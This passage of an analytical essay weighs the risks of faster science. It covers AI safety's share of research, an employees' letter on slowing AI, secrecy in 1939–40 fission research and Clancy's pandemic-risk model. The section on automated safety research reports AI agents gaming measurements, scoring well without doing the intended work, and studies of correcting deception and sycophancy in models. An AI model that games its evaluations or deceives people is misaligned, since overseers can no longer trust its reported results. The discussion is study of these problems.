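For AI, one test of the counterargument is whether safety work has become a larger share of the field or has merely grown along with it. The papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences, give a rough answer. An AI model sorted them by reading their titles and abstracts:

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety's share |
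|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

By this count, safety's share has risen about 25-fold since 2019. Some of the increase may be because researchers have more reason to mention safety in their abstracts now that the subject is popular. The count also leaves out reports, blog posts and unpublished company research, which include much of the work on safety.

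The kind of safety work matters too. Almost half of the 2,328 safety papers are about interpretability or alignment training, and both can also make AI systems more capable. Only nine papers are about control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm. Only three are about biological risks.

AI research outside safety has also grown quickly, from about 6,500 papers in 2023 to 11,500 in 2025, or 77%. If harmful discoveries rose at the same rate, the share without a defence would have had to fall by more than 43% in two years to keep the risk from rising. The number of safety papers grew more than sevenfold over that period, but nobody knows how many of them led to a defence.

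The number of people working full time on safety is less encouraging. One estimate puts it at about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Non-technical work such as policy accounted for most of the increase, growing from 100 people to 500. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, or about 26% growth a year. Submissions to NeurIPS have grown by about 27% a year since 2017, so the number of full-time technical safety researchers may have only roughly kept pace with the field.

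In the example in the previous section, Christiano assumed that 10% of researchers worked on safety. If 1,100 safety researchers made up 10% of the field, it would have only 11,000 people, but NeurIPS received nearly twice that many submissions in 2025. The true share is probably much smaller than 10%, although these estimates leave out people who work on safety part-time.

Those part-time contributors may explain why papers have grown faster than staff. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known connection to a specialist safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. This supports the case for growth because it suggests that a larger AI field brings in safety research by people whom no safety organisation hired. We can't tell from these counts whether their work is as useful.

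Funding is the hardest to compare, because AI companies rarely separate safety from their other spending. If each of the 1,100 full-time workers cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $550 million. That is between 0.1% and 0.3% of the $200 billion to $500 billion that Habryka estimated for all AI investment in 2023. The comparison is crude, since much of that investment paid for chips and buildings, but even if safety's share were ten times larger, it would be about 3% at most. Outside funding is also concentrated. Safety papers at the three conferences credit Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) 120 times and the next most common philanthropic funder 10 times.

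### The employees' letter

Concern about safety has nevertheless spread beyond the specialists. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the American government. That is slightly more than the estimated number of people working full-time on safety in 2025, though the two groups must overlap. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, the signatories wanted help developing tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and, as Fortune (2026) reports, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

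The letter's signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible but were not asking for one immediately. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, with 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Some of the anonymous signatories may have feared trouble at work, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi).

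The letter is good evidence that growth has put many worried people inside AI companies, where they can see problems that outsiders can't. It is weaker evidence that they can reduce the risk, because employees who think development is too fast can still work on speeding it up. Chief executives gave up little by signing, since the letter did not commit any company to slow down, and companies went on releasing new models that autumn.

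### Automated safety researchers

AI could also enlarge the safety field without anyone hiring more people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could correct faults in other models. They chose 10 faults that researchers can already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents had to improve several safety scores at once without making the models less capable. They proposed training methods and data, tested the results and tried again.

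The agents succeeded on all 10, according to Anthropic, whose Claude model did the research. The best fixes also worked on safety tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those they had practised on. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the measured gap, while human researchers closed 20%. The fixes did not reduce the models' general abilities, which makes companies more likely to adopt them. If results like these hold up more widely, safety research could grow as fast as companies can supply computing power.

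But Chen and colleagues chose problems with clear scores, and many important safety questions have none. In an earlier study, Anthropic had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weaker model is used to train a stronger one. The agents made good progress but sometimes scored well in unexpected ways without doing what the researchers wanted. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty was becoming how to design measurements that agents can improve without gaming them, rather than how to come up with ideas and test them. Another group found that each automated project could produce a couple of hundred sets of changes, and that people who read the records often misunderstood what the agents had done.

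*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such mistakes may be especially hard to catch. Training tends to remove the errors that human reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents trained the same way may also make the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each had a 50% chance of missing a flaw, all ten would miss it about 0.1% of the time. If they were copies with the same blind spot, they would all miss it 50% of the time, and adding more copies would not help.

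Automating research with AI agents could also lower safety's share of the field, even while producing much more safety research. Agents can work on capabilities too, where results are often easy to score, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text. Many safety questions depend on human judgement, such as whether a model that behaves well in every test would also behave well when nobody was testing it. If agents most speed up the work that is easy to score, capabilities could improve faster than safety defences, even at a company that assigns the same number of agents to each.

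## Does holding results back delay a harmful discovery?

People who want to publish a dangerous result often argue that somebody else would have found it anyway. The scientists who built the horsepox virus used a version of this argument, and so did Christiano when he defended his work on human feedback. Somebody else usually would find the result eventually, but the argument is much stronger if that would take a month than if it would take thirty years.

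Counterfactual delay is how much later a discovery would have come without a given person or paper. Suppose a laboratory publishes a dangerous method in 2030, and another laboratory would otherwise have published it in 2033. The counterfactual delay is three years. If the first laboratory had withheld the method, the rest of the world would have had three more years to prepare, but people who could have used the method to build a defence would not have had it during that time.

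The delay depends on the size of the field. If each of n other groups would take 20 years on average to make the discovery, and their chances are independent and steady, the first of them will take about 20/n years. The unilateralist's curse also makes a secret harder to keep in a larger field:

| Other groups | Average wait until one of them makes the discovery | Chance that all would keep it secret, if each is 95% likely to |
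|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 90% |
| 10 | 2 years | 60% |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 0.6% |

As a field grows, the case for holding back any one paper therefore weakens, even though the harmful discovery is getting closer. Holding results back works best while a field is small, but few people may believe at that stage that there is anything to fear. The best-documented example of scientists facing this problem is the research on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms.

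### Five years of missing it

The table assumes that groups miss a discovery independently, but they may not. Physicists first split uranium in 1934 and did not realize it. *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (Holden, 1989) reports that a paper suggested the right explanation almost immediately, but nobody took it seriously, including the woman who wrote it. Nuclear physicists were making discoveries almost daily at the time, yet they took almost five more years to recognize fission.

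After the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence of nuclear fission in January 1939, others confirmed it within days. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes successful experiments in Copenhagen in mid-January, at Columbia University in New York on 25 January, and in Washington and Baltimore three days later. Luis Alvarez of the University of California read about fission in a newspaper and saw the effect in his own laboratory the next day.

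Holding back any one of these confirmations would have caused a delay of a few days, while holding back the original insight might have caused a delay of years. Some of the Columbia physicists agreed on 27 January to keep their result "rigorously quiet", but Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi had announced the German discovery at a conference the day before. By then, hearing that uranium could split was enough for an experienced group to confirm it.

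### Szilard's early warning

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, began worrying about nuclear weapons before anyone knew about fission. He imagined a chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atom and releases more neutrons, which strike more atoms. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he wrote to the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists share results in the dangerous area only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), quotes Szilard's prediction that many people would think action premature until it was too late.

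British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the elements he had in mind. Some suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. They also thought that secrecy would corrupt science by removing open criticism.

The physicists had good reasons to doubt Szilard at the time. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian points out that the patent relied on a nuclear process nobody had observed, and that Szilard mixed one good idea with many wrong ones. If scientists had hidden their results whenever a colleague had a worry this speculative, they would have hidden a lot of harmless work. In 1935 the physicists could have started a secrecy agreement with few people and little to hide, but they had almost no evidence that they needed one.

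### Two groups and a telegram

After January 1939, the most important question was whether uranium released neutrons when it split. In a chain reaction, each split atom must cause at least one more to split, on average. Since some neutrons escape or get absorbed, each split would have to release well over one neutron.

Physicists everywhere were excited about fission, but according to Weart only two groups were doing this experiment. It required ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot led one group in Paris, with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. The other was at Columbia, where Szilard and Fermi worked. By mid-March, both had found neutrons.

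Szilard had raised secrecy with Fermi weeks earlier, and Fermi had replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. It took Fermi another two years to believe that anyone could build a bomb, according to *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002).

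On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that American scientists might decide to withhold their results, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters. He mentioned that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but said nothing about secrecy. The Paris group waited for a cable, heard nothing for weeks, and published its discovery of the neutrons in March.

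On 15 March German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi again, who agreed to accept a majority vote. The Columbia group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the papers it had just submitted. The French paper came out before Szilard could cable Paris, but nobody had yet published the number of neutrons each split atom released, and Szilard thought this number was still worth protecting.

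At the end of March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, sent Paris a telegram that he and Szilard had written. They proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan. Bohr doubted that it would work but went along with it, and a Washington group that had been studying neutrons from uranium promised to cooperate.

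The French refused. Weart pieced together their reasons from letters and later interviews:

- Joliot believed in open international science and disliked secrecy in principle.
- As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they doubted that every laboratory would comply.
- If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they considered a nearer prospect than a bomb.
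- Private manuscripts would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- They had learned of an American news release about neutrons from uranium and concluded that the secret was already out.

The last reason was partly a mistake, because the release described neutrons that uranium gives off some seconds after it splits, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), attributes the refusal more simply to a letter that *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined the agreement. Weart's version is more convincing because he had access to the participants' papers and memories.

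Most of these reasons made sense for one laboratory considering its own position. Weart thinks the plan came very close to succeeding, and Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded the French if either had written to them about it. But the plan needed everyone's consent, so one refusal ended it, and the Columbia group let *Physical Review* print its papers.

### A week in April

The French finished a new paper on 7 April, and *Nature* published it on 22 April. It estimated that each split atom released between three and four neutrons. The correct figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Columbia's earlier estimate of two had made one look barely possible.

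Governments responded fast. Badash and colleagues report that on 24 April two Hamburg chemists wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. Two days later a British minister asked officials to obtain whatever uranium Belgium had. On 29 April a German ministry held a conference that decided to secure all the uranium in the country. When war broke out in September, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted to fission.

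Such direct evidence that a paper led people to start research on a weapon is rare. It is less clear how much later they would have started without it. Hahn and Strassmann worked in Berlin, newspapers had been discussing atomic explosions since February, and in June one of Hahn's colleagues published an article on whether nuclear energy had practical uses. These dates are not enough to put a figure on the delay, but months seem more likely than years. British interest also soon faded, and had almost disappeared when new calculations revived it in the spring of 1940.

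The paper also encouraged British research that later helped the Allies. According to Wellerstein, the turning point for the American bomb project came in 1941, when British scientists convinced American officials that a bomb was practical. Withholding the paper in April 1939 might therefore have slowed both sides.

### The self-censorship of 1940

Physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when the war began. Those in America, which was still neutral, mostly kept publishing. Smyth counts nearly one hundred papers on fission by 6 December 1939, or about two a week in the eleven months after Hahn and Strassmann's paper.

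Szilard began by holding back his own work. In February 1940 he sent *Physical Review* a long paper concluding that a nuclear reactor could probably work, and asked the editor not to print it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold his doctoral thesis. Szilard recognised that not publishing hurts young scientists more than famous ones, and suggested to a government committee that scientists who gave up a publication should receive extra pay.

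Anderson and Fermi had a more important result. They had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slower neutrons split uranium more easily. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had decided a year earlier that secrecy was hopeless, now took Szilard's side, and Fermi complied.

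In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also split. About three weeks later, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process in *Physical Review*. They had not seen its connection with fission, so they had no reason to hold it back. A voluntary agreement to withhold results offers little protection when other researchers do not recognize the danger in their own work.

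Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped persuade American physicists that they needed a system. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. A small committee decided which papers were harmless. Breit promised that the rest would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful and stresses that it was voluntary.

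APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 withheld letters and articles that the editor of *Physical Review* prepared for publication in 1946. Two of them, submitted in January and March 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg, one of their authors, shared a Nobel Prize for the work with a colleague in 1951, so the delay does not seem to have denied them credit.

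Several things had changed since 1939. France was falling to the German army, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also needed only American cooperation, and almost all important American physics papers went through one journal. A field with hundreds of journals, or one where authors can post papers online themselves, would have no single place to hold papers back.

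The system also outlasted its purpose. The people who built its early stages expected them to be temporary. Wellerstein traces the system from individual silence to review by journals, then to civilian government secrecy, and finally to the army's control of the Manhattan Project.

### Which steps became public

Weart argues that the bomb had no single secret. He lists the main discoveries that led to it, some of which physicists published at the time:

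| Discovery | Date | Where | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombardment can make ordinary atoms radioactive | 1934 | France, Italy | Yes |
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Germany, Denmark, Sweden | Yes |
| Splitting releases neutrons, two or three per atom | 1939 | America, France | Yes |
| The rare form of uranium, U-235, is the one that splits | 1939 | America | Yes |
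| A reactor can work with a suitable moderator | June 1939 to February 1940 | America, France, Germany, Soviet Union | No |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Spring 1940 | America | No |
| Reactors can produce plutonium | Spring 1940 | America | No |
| It is possible to separate enough U-235 for a bomb | Spring 1940 | Britain | No |

Secrecy about the reactor accomplished little, because physicists in four countries reached the same conclusions without reading one another's. Secrecy seems more likely to have delayed the last three discoveries, since Weart credits each to one country. But others soon had Turner's idea too. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed in July 1940 that a reactor could make a new explosive element, and Smyth mentions a British letter from December that suggested investigating plutonium. Holding back Turner's paper probably delayed the idea elsewhere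 by a few months at most.

Smyth says that by June 1940 physicists had discovered the principal facts about fission and revealed them to the scientific world. The censors were protecting the remaining discoveries, which were the hardest to make and the most expensive to use. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had argued in 1939 that building a bomb raised no ethical problem because there was no secret, and every large laboratory would get the same results. He was nearly right about the basic science but wrong about what followed, since only one country built a bomb during the war.

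### The graphite measurement

Fermi's unpublished figure for carbon is the usual example of a secret that made a difference. German scientists made their own measurements of graphite, a form of carbon, and reported in January 1941 that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

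Some historians doubt this. Mark Walker, who has studied the German project in detail, argues that German army scientists knew impurities could explain the bad result. Another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had shown that traces of other elements in graphite absorb many neutrons. Walker argues that the army chose heavy water because it expected sufficiently pure graphite to cost too much, while a factory in occupied Norway already made heavy water. If so, the Germans already partly knew what they would have learned from Fermi's number. It might still have helped them, since a firm figure from a respected rival could have made the expense look worthwhile.

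Even with a graphite reactor, Germany would have been far from a bomb. In 1942 German officials decided against an industrial effort because they did not expect it to produce a weapon in time for the war. The Americans went ahead with one and spent about $2 billion. The secrecy may have closed off one route for Germany, but there is little reason to think it was the main reason Germany didn't build a bomb.

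It also misled people the Americans did not want to mislead. Weart says that the French scientists who escaped to Britain were committed to heavy water, and that the British followed their lead and considered carbon unpromising.

### What the silence told the Soviet Union

Early in 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library to see whether foreign scientists had responded to his discovery about uranium. He found no responses, and almost nothing about fission from the leading Western physicists. He concluded that they had stopped publishing because they were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one too.

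The absence of new papers was itself an attention hazard. Flyorov could draw a conclusion from it because nearly a hundred papers had appeared in 1939 and then publication had stopped. Censorship was only one reason. Smyth says that most American physicists soon moved into war work, and that papers for Breit's committee to review dwindled almost to nothing.

It is hard to know how much the letter mattered. Soviet spies had reported on the British project in 1941, so the Soviet government had better evidence than missing articles when it restarted uranium research in late 1942. But the episode suggests that a field should start holding back results before it attracts attention, or keep publishing enough harmless work that readers do not notice a gap.

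After the Second World War, American scientists argued about whether secrecy could last. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a manuscript by nine young physicists who considered scientific secrecy futile. Vannevar Bush, who had run American war research, told President Truman that the real secret was mostly in how to build the bombs and make their materials. He added that America could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after America's. That gap is a poor measure of how much secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb, because the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project and had to build factories and find uranium.

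### How often do people make the same discovery?

Fission is a single, unusual case. Sociologists have looked for a broader answer by collecting discoveries that two or more people made independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148, including calculus, oxygen and the telephone. They argued that inventions become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts.

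In the early 1960s Robert Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and the other 17 had between five and nine. Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas and suggested that most discoveries with a single discoverer would have been made by others too, if those researchers hadn't dropped the question when they saw the answer in print.

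These counts permit a rough estimate of how replaceable a discoverer is. Suppose many people could make a discovery, each with a small independent chance, and that m of them would do so on average. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, in which

triple discoveries / double discoveries = m / 3

Merton's counts of 51 triple and 179 double discoveries give an m of about 0.85. Comparing quadruple with triple discoveries, where the ratio is m/4 instead of m/3, gives 1.33. If m is about 1, the chance that nobody else would have made a given discovery in the same period is about e^(−1), or 37%. This matches the earlier formula for N researchers, since (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np) when p is small.

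On this estimate, the claim that "someone else would have found it" is true more often than not, but far from always. The true m is higher, and discoverers are easier to replace, if Merton was right that people abandon questions once somebody answers them, but m is lower if the lists treat loosely similar ideas as the same discovery.

The time between multiple discoveries is more relevant to secrecy. Merton found that about 20% came within a year of each other and another 18% within two years, while 34% were at least ten years apart. Darwin, for example, outlined natural selection in 1842 but did not publish the theory until 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same idea. He had no serious rival for those 16 years, in a field where few people were working on the question.

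The lists are therefore a weaker defense of publishing a dangerous paper than their length suggests. They are evidence that someone else would often have made the same discovery, but if that would have taken ten years, the delay leaves a lot of time to prepare. The lists also omit discoveries that nobody made a second time and discoveries that people successfully hid.

### When access to knowledge changes

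Economists have studied events that cut people off from knowledge, or gave them access to it, for reasons largely unrelated to those people's work. Comparing the people affected with similar, unaffected people gives better evidence of causation than a list of famous discoveries.

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, in areas such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Inventors under an order could not disclose their inventions or apply for patents abroad until it was lifted, which in nearly all cases happened when the war ended. Daniel Gross found that the orders made the hidden inventions harder to commercialise and reduced the number of later inventions that built on them. The orders also seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. This suggests that others did not quickly invent the same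 things, since the orders should then have had little effect. However, economists usually trace later inventions through citations, which can miss inventors who independently reproduced a hidden idea and so had nothing to cite.

Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger examined a larger break, when the First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed it separated two scientific communities that had read each other's work. The economists compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Productivity fell about twice as much among those who had depended on the top 1% of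 research as among those who had depended on the top 3%.

This result suggests that a field could slow others down by withholding a few of its best papers, though perhaps by less than in the study. The scientists studied lost access to journals, conferences and conversations with foreign colleagues for years, and the conversations may have taught them tacit knowledge that no article contained.

Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger studied a change that made information easier to get rather than harder. Between 1975 and 1997, before most people could search patents online, the US Patent Office opened collections of patents in libraries around the country. Anyone could already request the documents, so the libraries revealed nothing secret. Patenting near these libraries rose by 8% to 20% compared with similar regions, and the effect disappeared once the internet gave everyone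 access.

As a rough illustration, these figures imply that a project that takes ten years with easy access to such knowledge would take between 10.8 and 12 years with less easy access. A delay of ten months to two years is modest, but it comes from a small change in convenience. Hiding a result completely could cause a longer delay, or almost none if a rival was about to find it.

### How far the evidence reaches

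All three studies are evidence against the claim that withholding results makes no difference at all. People produced less when they lost access to knowledge and more when they gained it. Withholding results would presumably also slow a harmful project that relies on published research, but it would slow most defensive projects too. Because the studies measured ordinary science and invention, which is mostly beneficial, they are better evidence of how much useful work secrecy holds back than of how much harm it prevents.

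Applying averages to a single dangerous result is also risky. The economists measured thousands of scientists and inventors, whereas the outcome for a weapon may depend on one determined group that is already close. That group might have spies, as the Soviet Union did, or reach the idea by itself, as von Weizsäcker did. In discussing the atomic bomb, Ord (2022) warns that developing such a technology is partly a matter of chance, with "no guarantee it would turn out the same way twice". Historians also know most about secrets that eventually came out, so the evidence would omit secrecy's greatest successes, which are any secrets that scientists kept completely.

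The fission case suggests that silence has the best chance of delaying a discovery when few groups are working on the problem. Silence did least to delay ideas that several groups were close to, such as the reactor, and might have done more to delay a difficult measurement that few could make well. It was easiest to arrange while two laboratories were doing the crucial experiment, and much harder after a hundred papers had been published. A field that doubles its workforce, or assigns thousands of AI agents to the same questions, moves towards the bottom of the table at the start of this section, where the next discovery is only weeks away.

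Even a short delay can be valuable if something important happens before it ends. In 1940 the Allies only needed to stay ahead of Germany in understanding reactors until the war was over. For mirror bacteria there is no comparable date, because nobody knows of an adequate defence that a few extra years would provide. In AI, the four-month lag of open-weight models is long enough to patch a good deal of software but too short to develop and test a new vaccine.

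## Do the benefits of faster science outweigh the added risk?

Delaying research also delays its benefits, because the same science that might help someone build a weapon cures diseases and raises incomes. Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, tried to weigh these benefits against the risk in a report he drafted in 2023 and revised in 2024. He told 80,000 Hours that he had at first thought it obvious that faster science was good, but came to see that as a mistake.

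*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) considers a future in which small groups, or even individuals, can engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. Clancy calls this period the "time of perils". Faster science would make people richer and healthier, but it would also make the time of perils start sooner.

### A year without science

Clancy imagines that the world stops doing science for one year and then resumes. People lose some progress, but the time of perils starts a year later. If the lost progress is worth more than the delay, science is worth its risks.

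He introduces the calculation with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. During that time, everyone has an extra chance d of dying each year. An extra year of science now means the child spends one more year in danger. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the expected cost is d times two lifetimes. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit, through a higher income (a proportional gain in lifetime welfare of x) and a longer life (a gain of y). Science is worthwhile if

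2d < x + y

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. He measures welfare by the logarithm of income and counts a year of healthy life as 2 units, so x is 0.0025/2, or about 0.125%. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56% of that rise, so y is about 0.26%. The break-even value of d is half the sum of x and y, or about 0.19% a year.

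In his full model, he assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person. An engineered virus could cross the world in weeks, so the harm can arrive decades before the benefits. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that something, such as transformative AI or a collapse of civilisation, changes the world so much that past trends no longer predict the effects of science. With these assumptions added, the break-even risk is between 0.13% and 0.15% a year.

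Some of the inputs are guesses. To get the income figure, for example, Clancy assumes that a year without science would cut technological progress by a quarter, based partly on how often patents cite scientific papers. But even if the benefits were half as large, the break-even risk would still be about 0.07%.

### The forecasting tournament

To estimate the danger, Clancy used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts, including 14 on biological risk. They made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, and then debated the other group. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions it could check by 2024 or 2030. For some longer-term questions, it rewarded people for correctly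 predicting one another's forecasts.

After the debates, the median forecasts that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period were:

| Type of pathogen | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Biological risk experts | 1.2% | 8% | 10% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
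| Not engineered | Biological risk experts | 1% | 5% | 8% |

Clancy converted these forecasts into annual risks. The experts' figures imply a 0.18% chance of such an engineered pandemic each year until 2030 and a 0.35% chance each year from then until 2050. This rise fits the idea of a time of perils, though Clancy calls the evidence weak because the forecasts varied so much.

He then estimated how many people such pandemics would kill. On the superforecasters' figures, the time of perils would add 0.0021 percentage points to each person's annual chance of dying, equivalent to having a pandemic every 48 years as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021. On the experts' figures, it would add 0.0385 percentage points, equivalent to one such pandemic every two and a half years.

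### When civilisation is not at stake

Even the experts' figure is well below the break-even risk. Clancy compares the average dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. The table shows how many times more welfare the science produces, using two models of its effect on health:

| Danger assumed | Added risk of death per year | Return with simple health model | Return with realistic health model |
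|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters' | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Experts' | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even | 0.15% (simple) or 0.13% (realistic) | 0 | 0 |

In the simple model, a year without science slows population growth forever, so the model counts the welfare of people who are never born as a result. In the realistic model, births stay constant and medical progress slows as lifespans approach a limit. Clancy prefers the realistic model, which produces his headline figure of about 70.

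That figure is an average, and an extra dollar may achieve less. With the crowding exponent of 0.3 used earlier, an extra dollar would yield 30% of the average, or about 21 times the benchmark. Crowding would not change the break-even risk if it reduced harmful and beneficial discoveries equally.

Engineered pandemics would have to kill half of humanity about every 320 years, or 1% about every six and a half years, to reach the break-even risk in the simple model. The result also depends little on when the danger starts. If it began next year instead of in 15 years, the break-even risk would fall only from 0.15% to 0.13%.

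### When extinction is possible

Extinction would also destroy everything people might have enjoyed after the present era. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a 1 in 4,375 chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen each year during the time of perils. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a chance of 1 in 625,000, about 140 times lower.

He measures the value of that later future in years of present welfare, where one year is the total welfare of the roughly 8 billion people alive today over 12 months. His figures imply that, in the realistic model with the experts' forecasts, the ordinary net benefit of a year of science is about eight days of present welfare.

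If the future is worth F years, the expected loss from a 1 in 4,375 chance of losing it is F/4,375 years. This equals eight days when F is about 95, which is where Clancy's threshold of roughly 100 years comes from. If the future is worth more than that and the experts are right, the world would do better to pause science for a year. The threshold is 472 years in the simple health model because the benefits of science are larger in that model.

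Using the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 19,000 years in the realistic model and 91,000 in the simple one. The economist Tyler Cowen once said he expected Earth to have something like 10 billion people for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Someone who shared his view might favour a pause if they accepted the experts' forecasts, but probably not if they accepted the superforecasters'.

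The answer also depends on whether future welfare counts less than present welfare. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, the future of a civilisation like today's, with incomes growing 1% a year, would be worth about 95 years of present welfare. American government guidance from 2023 recommended rates as low as 1.1% for the most distant effects. A rate that low would favour a pause under the experts' forecasts, but under the superforecasters' forecasts the rate would have to be below about 0.05%.

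### Which forecasts to believe

Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. One reason is that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, and so presumably understood the opposing arguments, tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. He also suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. People who worried most about AI gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism rather than special knowledge.

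These are reasonable arguments, but the extinction forecasts are the weakest part of the data. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the institute kept questions about extinction from pathogens out of the debates because written arguments might have created information hazards. Participants answered those questions only in surveys before and after the tournament. Clancy's reassurance that both sides had heard each other's arguments therefore applies less to the extinction forecasts, which matter most.

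Only seven biological risk experts completed the final survey. The original group of 14 included eight graduate students, and the institute had recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk, so the group may not represent the field. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 fell from 0.1% to 0.01% between the two surveys, which would change Clancy's threshold by roughly a factor of ten.

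The institute has since checked forecasts on 38 questions whose answers are now known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. People who did well on these questions were no more likely than others to hold any particular view about long-term risks. The results therefore do little to support Clancy's preference for superforecasters, or a preference for experts.

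Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. This matters for biology because AI may make engineered viruses easier to produce.

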